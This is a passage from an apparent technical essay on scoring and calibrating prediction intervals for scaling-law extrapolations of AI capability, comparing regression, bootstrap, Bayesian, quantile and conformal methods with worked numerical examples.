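The third forecaster would rank last on total score, but the decomposition shows that doubling the width of their intervals would put them level with the best. The fixed interval has no miscalibration to correct, so only new information can improve it. Like the third forecaster, an extrapolation model with good central forecasts and intervals that are too narrow could improve its score by widening them, if the needed correction is stable enough to learn from earlier forecasts.

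This can happen with real data too. On school achievement records, most of the eight methods that Allen and colleagues tested had more miscalibration than discrimination. They scored worse than a single fixed interval would have, although every method's coverage was between 87 and 91 percent.

Allen and colleagues' method for estimating the three terms typically needs at least 500 cases. Tests of scaling laws rarely come close to that. *Skaling* withheld 112 runs, and Bryant and Liu's far extrapolation had only seven targets. The method also works poorly when many intervals lie inside one another, because it groups similar intervals by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, and neither of two nested intervals is higher.

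Bracher and colleagues split the score in a simpler way that works for any number of cases. They report the average interval width, the average penalty for outcomes above the intervals and the average penalty for outcomes below them. Even with only seven targets, these averages can show whether an extrapolation model scored worse because its intervals were too wide or because they missed the outcomes, and whether capability was above or below the intervals when they missed.

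## Where do an extrapolation's intervals come from, and why do they fail far out?

A fitted scaling curve gives only one number for each target, so forecasters need a separate method to get an interval. Common methods are a regression formula, refitting the curve to resampled data, Bayesian inference, quantile regression, and conformal calibration. They differ in which sources of error they include.

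Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, classify the sources of error in a way that also applies to scaling laws. Noise is the scatter of individual runs around the true curve, and more runs do not reduce it. Uncertainty about the curve's constants comes from having few runs, so it shrinks as runs are added. Misspecification remains however many runs there are. Domain shift means the relationship itself differs between the fitted data and the target. Haußmann and colleagues warn that most methods for stating uncertainty are calibrated only for targets from the same distribution as the data. A target with 1,000 times the compute of any fitted run falls outside that distribution.

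### The regression formula

Suppose a developer has trained seven models with 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, spaced half a power of ten apart, and has tested each on a benchmark. The developer converts each score S to its logit, ln(S/(1 − S)), which is 0 for a score of 50 percent and 1 for a score of 73 percent, and then fits a straight line relating the logit to x, the base-10 logarithm of compute. The residual spread s, a typical distance between a model's logit and the line, is 0.2.

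The textbook prediction interval for a new run extends on each side of the line by

half-width = t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is 7, x̄ is the average of the runs' x values, 22.5, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄, also 7. For a 90 percent interval, t is 2.015, the 95th percentile of a t distribution with five degrees of freedom (seven runs minus two fitted constants). If the developer knew the noise level exactly, 1.645 would be enough, but t is larger because the developer has to estimate the noise from only seven runs.

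Each term under the root represents one source of error. The 1 is the noise in the new run, 1/n is the uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term is the uncertainty about its slope, which grows as the target moves away from the data. At 10²⁵ FLOP the terms are 1, 0.14 and 0.89, and the half-width is 0.575. At 10²⁷ FLOP the slope term rises to 2.89 and the half-width to 0.81. If the line predicts a score of 50 percent at 10²⁷ FLOP, the interval runs from 31 to 69 percent.

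The same widening appears in forecasts of loss. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, fit a power law to synthetic pilot runs and show that uncertainty about the exponent adds uncertainty to the forecast in proportion to its logarithmic distance from those runs. Their 90 percent band describes the average loss at a given compute, so it omits the noise in a single run. In the seven-run example, such a band has half-widths of 0.41 and 0.70, compared with 0.575 and 0.81 for the prediction interval, so a reader who confused the two would be overconfident. Zhao and Ren also point out that their band depends on the assumed floor and power law. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, and a change in the training method or data can alter the curve.

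The regression formula therefore accounts for noise and uncertainty about the constants, but not for uncertainty about the choice of curve. It also assumes that the runs' deviations from the line are independent. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so they may all lie above or all lie below the general trend, in which case seven of them carry less information than the formula assumes.

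### How the error grows when the curve is wrong

Suppose the fitted line is exactly right up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true slope beyond that point is 0.3 logits per power of ten lower than the fitted slope. The forecast is then too high by 0.3 logits at 10²⁵ FLOP and by 0.9 at 10²⁷.

| Target | Powers of ten beyond the last run | Half-width of the 90% interval | Error of the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
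| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0 | 0.488 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 0.575 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 0.685 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 0.810 | 0.9 |

The interval covers the target at 10²⁵ but not the one at 10²⁷. The error exceeds the interval's half-width from about 2.5 powers of ten beyond the last run. The developer could not have detected the change from the seven runs, because it comes after all of them.

These figures leave out noise in the runs and in the target. If the whole exercise were repeated many times with a true noise level of 0.2, the intervals would cover the outcome about 76 percent of the time at 10²⁵ and about 39 percent at 10²⁷. A developer who checked only the nearer target would probably find the outcome inside the interval and could conclude that the method works.

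Far from the data, the interval's half-width grows by about 0.15 per power of ten (t · s/√Sxx). A permanent change in slope eventually takes the trend outside the interval if it is larger than this rate, but never if it is smaller. The rate depends on how precisely the seven runs determine the slope, not on how much slopes tend to change.

More data of the same kind make the problem worse, because the developer becomes more certain of a slope that no longer applies. With ten runs at each of the seven compute levels, the half-widths shrink to 0.35 at 10²⁵ and 0.38 at 10²⁷. The error at 10²⁷ is still 0.9, so coverage there falls from 39 percent to about 1 percent.

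The true value can also fall outside the interval without a sudden break in the trend. Suppose the true logit curves gently throughout, following a straight line minus 0.05 · (x − 22.5)². A line fitted to the seven runs then differs from the true logit by at most 0.06 within the fitted range, far less than the noise of 0.2. But the difference grows with the square of the distance from x = 22.5, reaching 0.26 at 10²⁵ and 0.96 at 10²⁷, so the interval again covers the nearer target and misses the farther one.

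The developer could allow for such a bend by adding a squared term to the fit. With the same residual spread, the half-widths become 1.15 at 10²⁵ and 3.7 at 10²⁷. Around a forecast of 50 percent, the interval at 10²⁷ would run from about 2 to 98 percent. So most of the straight-line forecast's apparent precision comes from assuming that the line is straight. Seven noisy runs cannot establish that assumption, because the standard error of the estimated bend is 0.09, nearly twice the bend in the example.

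### Bootstrap refitting

Many scaling curves have no simple formula for the interval like the one for a straight line, but a forecaster can use a bootstrap instead. The forecaster draws a new dataset of the same size from the original runs, with replacement, then refits the curve and records the new forecast. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the forecasts forms the interval.

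The range of refitted forecasts shows how much the fitted curve depends on which runs were in the data. It includes uncertainty about the curve's constants but omits the noise in the new run and uncertainty about the choice of curve. Bryant and Liu, who used such refits to measure the errors of their curves, advise against using this spread as a prediction interval. The spread shrinks as the number of runs grows, and it does not reflect the systematic error from a wrong curve.

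In the seven-run example, resampling whole runs would leave out the run at 10²⁴ about a third of the time, so it is better to keep the compute levels fixed and resample the residuals around the line. The resulting 90 percent bootstrap ranges have half-widths of about 0.28 at 10²⁵ and 0.48 at 10²⁷, narrower than the 0.575 and 0.81 from the regression formula. After the drop in slope, the bootstrap range misses even the target at 10²⁵.

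The forecaster can add a randomly drawn residual to each refitted forecast, which puts the noise back. This raises the half-widths to about 0.40 and 0.56. They are still too small, because residuals from a fit to seven runs are on average smaller than the true noise, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for that.

In one of Bryant and Liu's results, the spread across refits gives almost no sign of a large error. On the handwritten-digit runs, their curve missed the withheld high-compute losses by 0.127 on the logarithmic scale, or about 13 percent. Across 200 refits to resampled training runs, the middle 95 percent of errors ranged only from 0.125 to 0.129. The Chinchilla form missed by 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.328 to 0.334.

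A bootstrap can partly account for the choice of curve if the forecaster fits several functional forms to each resample and keeps the best fit. The interval then reflects differences among those forms' forecasts, but it still leaves out curves that none of the forms can produce.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the curve's constants, and updates it on the observed runs to get a posterior. The forecast averages over the posterior:

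p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

Here θ stands for the constants, y for the outcome and x for the target's compute. In practice, the forecaster draws constants from the posterior, simulates a noisy outcome from the curve with those constants, and repeats. The 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the simulated outcomes are the ends of the 90 percent interval.

Haußmann and colleagues split the variance of such a forecast into the average noise variance and the variance of the curve's prediction across the posterior. In the seven-run example, if we take the noise level of 0.2 as known and use a flat prior for the line's constants, both parts are about 0.04 at 10²⁵. At 10²⁷ the noise part is still 0.04, but the part from the constants triples to 0.12. If the noise level is also unknown, the standard uninformative prior gives exactly the same interval as the regression formula, so the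 Bayesian interval also misses the target at 10²⁷.

The Bayesian method has an advantage when the forecaster doubts the curve, because a prior can cover changes that the data do not show. Suppose the developer thinks the slope may change after 10²⁴, and gives the change a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 per power of ten. The half-widths grow to about 0.7 at 10²⁵ and 1.3 at 10²⁷, enough for the interval to cover both targets. But runs below 10²⁴ contain no information about a change above it, so the posterior for the change equals the prior. The extra width at 10²⁷ therefore depends entirely on the 0.2, which the developer has to justify with other evidence, such as how often other benchmarks' curves have bent. Lee and colleagues' Bayesian method uses a prior over many curve shapes for this reason.

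*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds partly Bayesian intervals for benchmark scores. Its data cover 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Models in a family, such as Qwen 2, share an architecture and a training procedure. Each family has four hidden skill levels, anchored to mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's skills are those levels plus an amount that depends on its parameter count and number of training tokens. An S-shaped curve converts the skills into an expected score on each benchmark, and the actual score varies around the expected one.

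To forecast the score of a model that nobody has evaluated, Cai and colleagues draw a set of constants from an approximate normal distribution around the fitted values. They then draw the skill levels of the model's family from their posterior, given the scores of the family's other models, and use these to draw a score. They repeat this many times, and the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles of the scores form a 95 percent interval. The interval includes noise and uncertainty about the constants and about how the family differs from others, but it leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve, because the S shape and the number of skills stay fixed.

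Cai and colleagues tested the method on large models withheld from the fit, including Qwen-2-72B, Llama-3-70B and Yi-1.5-34B, and nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores. They gave no coverage rate, so the result does not show whether the 95 percent intervals were well calibrated or too wide. Most of the width came from noise in individual scores, and little came from uncertainty in the estimated constants. The intervals were widest for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, where scores did not rise cleanly with model size. When they let the amount of noise depend on a model's size and training data, some intervals narrowed and others widened.

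The test involved only modest extrapolation. Smaller members of each family stayed in the data. Yi-1.5-34B has 3.8 times as many parameters as the next-largest model in its family, and SmolLM-1.7B has 4.7 times as many. At equal amounts of training data, these ratios correspond to about 0.6 and 0.7 orders of magnitude in compute. The full dataset extends to 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so scores from other families were available at the sizes of all the withheld models.

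The approximate distribution of the constants can itself be inaccurate. Cai and colleagues simulated data from their own model and checked how often 95 percent confidence intervals for its constants contained the true values. Most coverage rates were near 95 percent, but in the simulation with ten benchmarks, coverage for one benchmark's intercept fell from 90 percent with 100 families to 53 percent with 200. Cai and colleagues suggest computational difficulty as a possible cause. Such errors matter little when noise accounts for most of an interval's width, but they would matter more for a distant target, where most of the width comes from uncertainty about the constants.

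### Quantile regression

Quantile regression fits the ends of the interval directly, without modelling the distribution of errors around the curve. The forecaster fits one curve for the 5 percent quantile and another for the 95 percent quantile, choosing each to minimise the pinball loss. The data then determine the interval's width at each level of compute, and the noise does not need to be normal or equally large everywhere.

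Seven runs are far too few to fit lines for the 5 and 95 percent quantiles. A line that minimises the pinball loss for the 5 percent quantile has at most 5 percent of the runs strictly below it, which is 0.35 of a run when there are seven. So no run lies below the line, and it passes through runs at the lower edge of the data. The line for the 95 percent quantile does the same at the upper edge. When extended to 10²⁷, the two lines might diverge or cross, depending on the noise in a few runs.

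Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, avoid the shortage by training a model on many earlier training runs. The model, NeuNeu, is a neural network that forecasts a language model's benchmark accuracy later in its training. It takes in the accuracies measured so far, the amounts of compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of test text. It outputs five quantiles of the future accuracy, at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent. They trained it with the pinball loss on 144 runs (six model sizes on 24 datasets), each measured on 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves.

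The range between NeuNeu's 10 and 90 percent quantiles should contain 80 percent of outcomes. In tests on new runs, it contained 77.6 percent. For a version of the network given only the earlier accuracies, without the token probabilities, the figure was 74.6 percent. Both are slightly overconfident, but close to the target for forecasts that don't assume a curve.

Of the new runs, six had a new random seed, six used a dataset absent from NeuNeu's training data, and six came from other model families. Five of those last six were Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the largest model in NeuNeu's training data. The sixth, OLMo-Hybrid-7B, has a different architecture. NeuNeu used the first 20 percent of each run to forecast the rest, so the furthest target was at five times the observed compute, or 0.7 powers of ten beyond it. Forecasting the rest of a run that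 has already begun is a different task from forecasting a larger model that nobody has started to train.

Hu and colleagues report point error separately by distance for the billion-parameter runs, but give only one coverage figure for all distances. The figure would be the same if, for example, the intervals covered 90 percent of the nearer half of the targets and 65 percent of the farther half. It also comes from only 18 runs. Each run supplies many targets, but targets from the same run tend to rise and fall together, so the true coverage is less certain than the number of targets suggests.

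NeuNeu's intervals account for noise and some uncertainty about the shape of the curve, because its training data contain tasks that rise steadily, level off or get worse. They leave out uncertainty about the network's own weights and any pattern absent from the 144 runs. The logistic curve and broken power law that Hu and colleagues used for comparison had about four times as much error on the unfamiliar Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid runs as on runs that differed only in random seed. An interval based on the smaller errors would have been much too narrow for those model families.

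### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets the width of any forecasting method's interval from the errors the method has made on cases it was not fitted to. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits the curve to some of the runs, predicts the others and ranks the errors by size, from smallest to largest. With n errors, the half-width of a 90 percent interval is the size of the error at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

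The guarantee holds if the new error is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability that it is no larger than the error at the chosen position is at least 90 percent. The guarantee doesn't require normal noise or a correct curve. A bad curve has large errors on the calibration runs and so gets a wide interval.

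The method needs at least nine calibration errors for a 90 percent interval, because with eight it would require the ninth-smallest error, which doesn't exist. If the forecaster sets the upper and lower ends separately, with a 5 percent chance of a miss on each side, the minimum is 19. The developer with seven runs could not use either version with a simple split of the data.

Bryant and Liu calibrate on errors made by extrapolating in the direction of the forecast, because errors on randomly chosen calibration runs would measure interpolation. For a forecast at higher compute, they order the runs by compute, fit the curve to the lowest 40 percent and predict the loss of every run above that cutoff. They record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. They repeat this, raising the cutoff five percentage points at a time to 85 percent, and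 pool the errors from all ten fits.

The ends of the 90 percent interval come from the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the pooled errors, with a small correction for the number of errors. Suppose those quantiles are −0.02 and 0.03, and the curve predicts a loss of 2.00. The interval then runs from 2.00 · e^(−0.03) to 2.00 · e^(0.02), or 1.94 to 2.04. It extends further below the prediction than above it because the curve's larger errors were overestimates of the loss.

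This procedure's intervals account for noise, uncertainty about the constants, and any effects of a wrong curve that already appear in the data. If the true relationship bends steadily, fits to the smaller runs will have missed the larger ones in the same direction, and the interval will shift and widen accordingly. Bryant and Liu's intervals were wider for every curve form on the TinyStories runs, which were hard to fit with any of the forms, than on the Chinchilla runs. A bootstrap makes no comparable adjustment for the curve's past forecast errors.

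Pooling the errors has two drawbacks. The same run can appear above all ten cuts, so the errors are not independent. A grid of 400 runs gives about 1,500 errors, but they come from only 240 different runs. The pooled quantiles are also the same for every target, so the interval has the same relative width at twice the fitted compute as at 100 times. The forecaster could use only errors from runs about as far above their cut as the target is beyond the data, but there would be far fewer of them. There would be none if the target were further beyond the data than the largest run is above the lowest cut.

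Bryant and Liu tried the method on their seven far-extrapolation targets, none of which lay more than 0.7 powers of ten beyond the fitted compute. Their own curve and Farseer's both gave forecasts close to the observed losses, with narrow intervals. The Chinchilla form overestimated the losses and had a wider interval. Bryant and Liu report no coverage rate, and seven targets are too few to establish one. Intervals with a true coverage of only 70 percent would contain all seven outcomes about 8 percent of the time if the outcomes were independent.

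### Why the conformal guarantee lapses

Exchangeability requires that the target could have been any of the calibration cases, so choosing a target because it lies beyond all of them breaks the condition. Bryant and Liu's procedure instead makes the more plausible assumption that the step from the fitted runs to the target resembles the earlier steps from smaller runs to larger ones. This assumption can fail in two ways.

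One reason intervals fail far out is distance alone. Suppose the straight line is correct everywhere, and a forecaster has many calibration errors from forecasts like the seven-run one, all made one power of ten beyond the fitted data. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.285, so a 90 percent interval has a half-width of 0.47. Three powers of ten out, the standard deviation is 0.40, because any error in the estimated slope is multiplied by a greater distance. The same interval then covers only about 76 percent of outcomes.

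The other cause of failure is a change that begins beyond the calibration data. If the slope also drops by 0.3 after 10²⁴, the forecast at 10²⁷ is too high by 0.9 on average, and coverage falls to about 14 percent. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a difference between calibration cases and targets by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the targets. That correction is impossible here because no calibration case lies beyond the break. Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal calibration to NeuNeu's quantiles to obtain a coverage guarantee, but that guarantee would have the same limit. More calibration runs below 10²⁴ would only measure the errors from before the change more precisely.

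## When do the two kinds of metric rank models differently?

A point error depends only on how far the forecast is from the outcome. An interval score also depends on the width of the interval, so a model with a worse central forecast can have the better interval score.

### Three cases on a single target

Take a symmetric interval with half-width h, and let e be its central error, the distance from the middle of the interval to the outcome. The interval covers the outcome if e is no larger than h, and otherwise misses it by e − h. The interval score is therefore

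IS = 2h + (2/α) · max(0, e − h)

When two models forecast the same target and both intervals cover the outcome, each model's interval score is the width of its interval. The model with the narrower interval ranks higher, regardless of the point errors. For example, a model that was off by 0.30 with a half-width of 0.35 scores 0.70 and ranks above a model that was exactly right with a half-width of 0.40, which scores 0.80.

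If both intervals miss, the interval score simplifies to (2/α) · [e − (1 − α)h], where e is the central error and h is the half-width, so the models rank by e − (1 − α)h. With 90 percent intervals, each unit of half-width offsets 0.9 units of central error. The model with the larger error therefore gets the better interval score if its extra half-width is more than 1.11 times its extra error.

If only A misses, half of A's score is h_A + (e_A − h_A)/α and half of B's is h_B. B wins whenever

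h_B < h_A + (e_A − h_A)/α

Suppose A's 90 percent interval misses the outcome and B's covers it. B then gets the better interval score unless its half-width exceeds A's by at least ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of A's interval. B's point error doesn't affect this comparison, so B can win with a larger point error than A. B can also lose with a smaller point error if its interval is too wide.

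The interval score can reverse two models' ranking by absolute error on a single target only if their intervals have different half-widths. If the half-widths are equal, the models tie when both intervals cover the outcome, and otherwise the model with the smaller error scores better.

### The seven-run forecast against a flexible one

In the seven-run example, model A is the straight line a developer fitted to the logits of seven benchmark scores. The true slope dropped by 0.3 per power of ten after the last run, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Model B, whose numbers are made up, is a more flexible curve with somewhat worse central forecasts and much wider intervals.

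| Target | Model | Central error | Half-width | Interval score, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A | 0.3 | 0.575 | 1.15 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

At 10²⁵ both intervals cover the outcome, and A wins on both metrics because it has the smaller error and the narrower interval. At 10²⁷ A still has the smaller error, but its interval misses the outcome by 0.09, and the penalty of 1.8 more than doubles its interval score. B therefore has the better interval score, and its half-width could have been as large as 0.81 + 0.09/0.1 = 1.71 before A's score was better. If B's half-width grows evenly between the two targets, B's interval score becomes better than A's about 2.9 powers of ten beyond the last run.

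In benchmark terms, suppose A predicts a score of 50 percent at 10²⁷, with an interval from 31 to 69 percent. B predicts 57 percent, with an interval from 23 to 86 percent, and the actual score is 29 percent. B wins on the interval score, but if the actual score had been half a percentage point higher, A's penalty would have been small enough for A to win.

### The stated probability changes the order

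The ranking of the same two forecasts can reverse again if the developer scores intervals at another level. A's intervals come from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. If B's forecast is normal, its 90 percent half-width of 1.5 implies a standard deviation of 0.91, which determines its half-width at every other level.

| Level of the intervals at 10²⁷ | Half-width, A | Half-width, B | Score, A | Score, B |
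|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 1.17 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.50 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 1.03 | 1.79 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

At 50 percent, both intervals miss by a wide margin and the multiplier is only 4, so A ranks first because its central error is smaller. At 80 percent, B ranks first because it misses by 0.03, while A misses by 0.31. At 95 percent, both intervals cover the outcome, and A ranks first because its interval is narrower. A already leads with 91 percent intervals.

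The weighted interval score combines several levels, but the evaluator must also choose the weights. The score computed from the median and the 50 and 90 percent intervals is 0.55 for A and 0.66 for B, so A, with the lower score, ranks first. B does better only on the 90 percent interval, which has a weight of 0.1.

A researcher who chooses the level after seeing the outcome can therefore choose which model ranks first. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) describes this kind of manipulation and recommends disclosing the scoring function to the forecasters and fixing it before anyone looks at the data.

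### Why proper scores disagree about imperfect models

All the scores in the last table are proper, as is the log score, which favours B at 10²⁷ (−1.69 against −2.14, where higher is better). Proper scores can disagree by chance on a single outcome, but when both forecasts are imperfect, they can also keep disagreeing over any number of outcomes, because each score measures distance from the truth differently.

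Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, worked out when the choice of score stops mattering. Two forecasters get the same order from every proper score, in expectation, under three conditions:

- Their models are correctly specified.
- The models have no estimation error, so their constants are exactly right.
- Their information is nested, meaning that one forecaster knows everything the other knows.

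Suppose the better-informed forecaster reports the correct distribution given everything they know. They could have reported the other forecaster's distribution instead, since they have all the information behind it. Under any proper score, their own report does at least as well in expectation as the other forecaster's.

The argument also applies to point errors and interval scores. The absolute error of a median is a proper score, although it checks only the median. Under Patton's conditions, MAE and the interval score therefore cannot rank two models in opposite orders in the long run, though one may show a tie where the other shows a difference. If the two metrics keep ranking two extrapolation models in opposite orders over many targets, at least one of the conditions does not hold.

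Comparisons of scaling laws usually violate all three conditions. The true curve is unknown, researchers estimate the constants from a few runs, and the scaling laws may use different information. For example, one may use only the compute of models in a single family, while another uses the benchmark scores of many families.

Patton showed that breaking any one condition can be enough to change the ranking. In one simulation of a slowly changing series like inflation, Patton compared a correct model, with constants estimated from 100 observations, to a much simpler, incorrect model that forecast the next value to be the same as the last. Over 10,000 forecasts, the simple model had the lower squared error. The correct model did better under other losses, which are just as suitable for forecasts of a mean but weight the errors differently. A developer faces a similar choice between a straight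 line with two constants and a flexible curve that could match the truth but has too few runs to estimate its constants precisely.

In another simulation, Patton imitated daily stock returns and gave two forecasters different information. One knew how the average return changed from day to day, and the other knew how the volatility changed. For the 5 percent quantile, the forecaster who knew the volatility scored better under every loss Patton tried. For the 25 percent quantile, which forecaster scored better depended on which suitable loss Patton used. Similarly, an extrapolation model with a good central trend but a poor estimate of its uncertainty can do well on 50 percent intervals and badly on 90 percent ones.

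A third simulation also used stock returns, but with a long left tail. It compared a normal distribution with the raw distribution of the past 100 returns, using the CRPS with different weights on the two tails. The normal distribution scored better when both tails counted equally, but the raw distribution scored better when most of the weight was on the left tail, where the normal distribution fits worst.

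This sensitivity has exceptions. Patton found that the ranking of two professional forecasters in a survey about US inflation stayed the same under a wide range of scores. Some kinds of forecast also have so few suitable scores that those scores cannot disagree. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) proves this for one definition of the average of a set of shares that add up to one.

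### Averaging over near and far targets

Researchers testing extrapolation models usually report a single average over targets at several extrapolation distances. Errors and interval widths both tend to grow with distance, so the farthest targets can account for most of the average.

Suppose the slope in the seven-run example drops by 0.35 per power of ten instead of 0.3, which adds 0.05 per power of ten to both models' errors. Let B's half-width at 10²⁶ be 1.15, halfway between its values at the other two targets.

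| Target | Error, A | Error, B | Interval score, A | Interval score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 2.30 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.05 | 1.35 | 6.42 | 3.00 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.08 | 2.30 |

A has the smaller error at every distance and the better interval score at two of the three. Its average interval score is still a third worse than B's, because about 70 percent of A's total score comes from 10²⁷. With the original drop of 0.3, A would have had the better average, 1.98 against 2.30. A developer planning a run at 10²⁶ should prefer A with either drop, but the average favors A only with the smaller one.

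Far targets also dominate the average score when no interval misses badly, because an honest forecast's expected score is proportional to its spread. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) demonstrated this for the CRPS with two normal targets whose standard deviations were 0.1 and 1. The average was much more sensitive to relative errors on the second target, so a model that was better on that target would probably have the better average score even if it was much worse on the first.

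The interval score behaves the same way. Suppose model C's forecast has the right spread for the first target and half the right spread for the second, while model D's has a quarter of the right spread for the first and the right spread for the second. With 90 percent intervals, the expected interval score averages about 3.4 for C and 2.6 for D, so D ranks higher even though its relative error is larger. The log score ranks C higher. Compared with a forecast that has the right spread, C loses 0.8 on the second target and D loses 6.1 on the first, whatever the targets' standard deviations.

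Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled version of the CRPS that removes this dependence on spread and remains proper. They also give cases where the dependence is useful, such as forecasts of disease cases by county, where larger counties should count for more. Far targets may similarly deserve extra weight in capability forecasting if more important decisions depend on them. But an average score sets those weights implicitly, and they may not match anyone's priorities. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes the same implicit weighting when scores are averaged over several locations.

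A model's results at different target distances are also less independent than they look in a table with three rows, because one unlucky measurement at the edge of the fitted range can worsen all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives how an error in one run affects a fitted line's forecasts. The effect grows with the run's distance from the middle of the fitted range and, for runs away from the middle, also with the target's distance. In the seven-run example, if the last run's logit is 0.2 too high by chance, the forecast rises by 0.14 at 10²⁵ and by 0.22 at 10²⁷. The same error in the middle run raises both forecasts by only 0.03.

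Reporting the scores separately by distance shows where the models' ranking changes. Bracher and colleagues recommend this for epidemic forecasts because scores at longer horizons vary more and can dominate the average. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that a simple baseline model had an average weighted interval score of 35.8 for deaths one week ahead and 70.1 for deaths four weeks ahead, so a pooled average would give the longer horizon about twice the influence. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. Most models' coverage changed little between the horizons, unlike model A's in the seven-run example.

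Point errors need the same breakdown. Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct power law with the broken power law at several compute cut-offs between fitted and withheld runs. The power law's MAE stayed fairly low at every cut-off on most benchmarks, but in some cases the broken power law extrapolated better. *Skaling* splits its results by the ratio of training data to model size. Its proposed curve has the lowest error overall, but near the best ratio, a plain power law fitted separately at each ratio has a slightly lower error (0.77 against 0.88 percent).

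Counting how often each model wins keeps far targets from dominating the comparison, but an overconfident model can win on most targets despite having a worse expected score. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and two models give 90 percent intervals, one based on the correct standard deviation and the other on 85 percent of it. The second model has the worse expected interval score (4.27 against 4.13) but wins on 84 percent of targets, because its narrower interval usually covers the outcome too. On seven independent targets, it would win all seven about 31 percent of the time.

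In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) simulated the same pair of forecasts on 100,000 test sets. When they scored the 99 percent quantile on sets of four outcomes, the overconfident forecast did better in 91 percent of the sets. With 100 outcomes per set, that fell to 37 percent. Most scores are small, and a few misses produce very large ones. Short tests often contain no misses, which favors the overconfident forecast. The scores are more skewed for intervals with a higher stated probability. Comparing median scores fails for the same reason as counting wins.

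Corani and colleagues recommend dividing each score by a scaling factor, such as a reference model's error on the training data, before averaging. The score stays proper if the factor is fixed before the outcome is known, and scaling can make near and far targets count about equally. A comparison on seven targets can still favour the overconfident model, because so short a test may include too few misses to penalise it.

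### The objection that vague intervals win

At 10²⁷, model B had the better interval score with an interval from 23 to 86 percent, from which a developer can learn very little. Model A's interval, from 31 to 69 percent, missed by only two percentage points. The interval score can seem to reward B for giving a vague forecast.

However, the interval score penalizes an interval's full width on every target, which is why B, with its wide interval, lost at 10²⁵. Widening an interval improves the average score only if the stated interval misses too often.

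If the whole exercise were repeated many times, with noise of 0.2 in every run and the original drop in slope, A's forecast at 10²⁷ would be too high by 0.9 on average, and this error would have a standard deviation of 0.40. To show how much widening would help A, the table gives the expected scores of 90 percent intervals with three fixed half-widths around its forecast.

| Half-width at 10²⁷ | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
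|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 41% | 1.62 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.41 | 90% | 2.82 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 2.82 | over 99.99% | 5.64 | 0 | 5.6 |

Widening the interval to 1.41 greatly improves the score because the original interval was much too narrow. Doubling the half-width again removes almost all the remaining penalty, but the added width makes the score nearly as bad as it was originally. Correcting the slope would help more than any change in width. A well-calibrated interval around the right centre would have an expected score of about 1.7.

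Even perfectly calibrated intervals score badly if they are wider than the available information justifies. In a simulation by Allen and colleagues, one forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, while another knew the centre of each outcome's distribution. The first forecaster's intervals covered slightly more outcomes (91 against 88 percent), but they were 41 percent wider and scored 40 percent worse.

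The interval score can also rate a vague forecast as highly as a precise one. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example of a count from 0 to 3, the narrowest and widest 80 percent intervals tie because the extra width exactly offsets the penalties it avoids.

The objection is stronger for tests with few targets and high stated probabilities. If the outcome falls 0.09 outside A's interval, B can score at least as well with a half-width up to 0.9 larger than A's for 90 percent intervals, and up to 9 larger for 99 percent intervals. On a logit scale, an extra 9 on each side makes the interval cover practically every benchmark score. Over many targets, that width would worsen B's score each time, but on one target the penalty for a narrow miss by A can outweigh it.

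Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, object to the interval score for the opposite reason, that narrowness can make up for overconfidence. They consider an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct 90 percent interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who states only the point 0.5 and calls it a 40 percent interval has a better expected score, 0.83, although that interval has no chance of containing the outcome.

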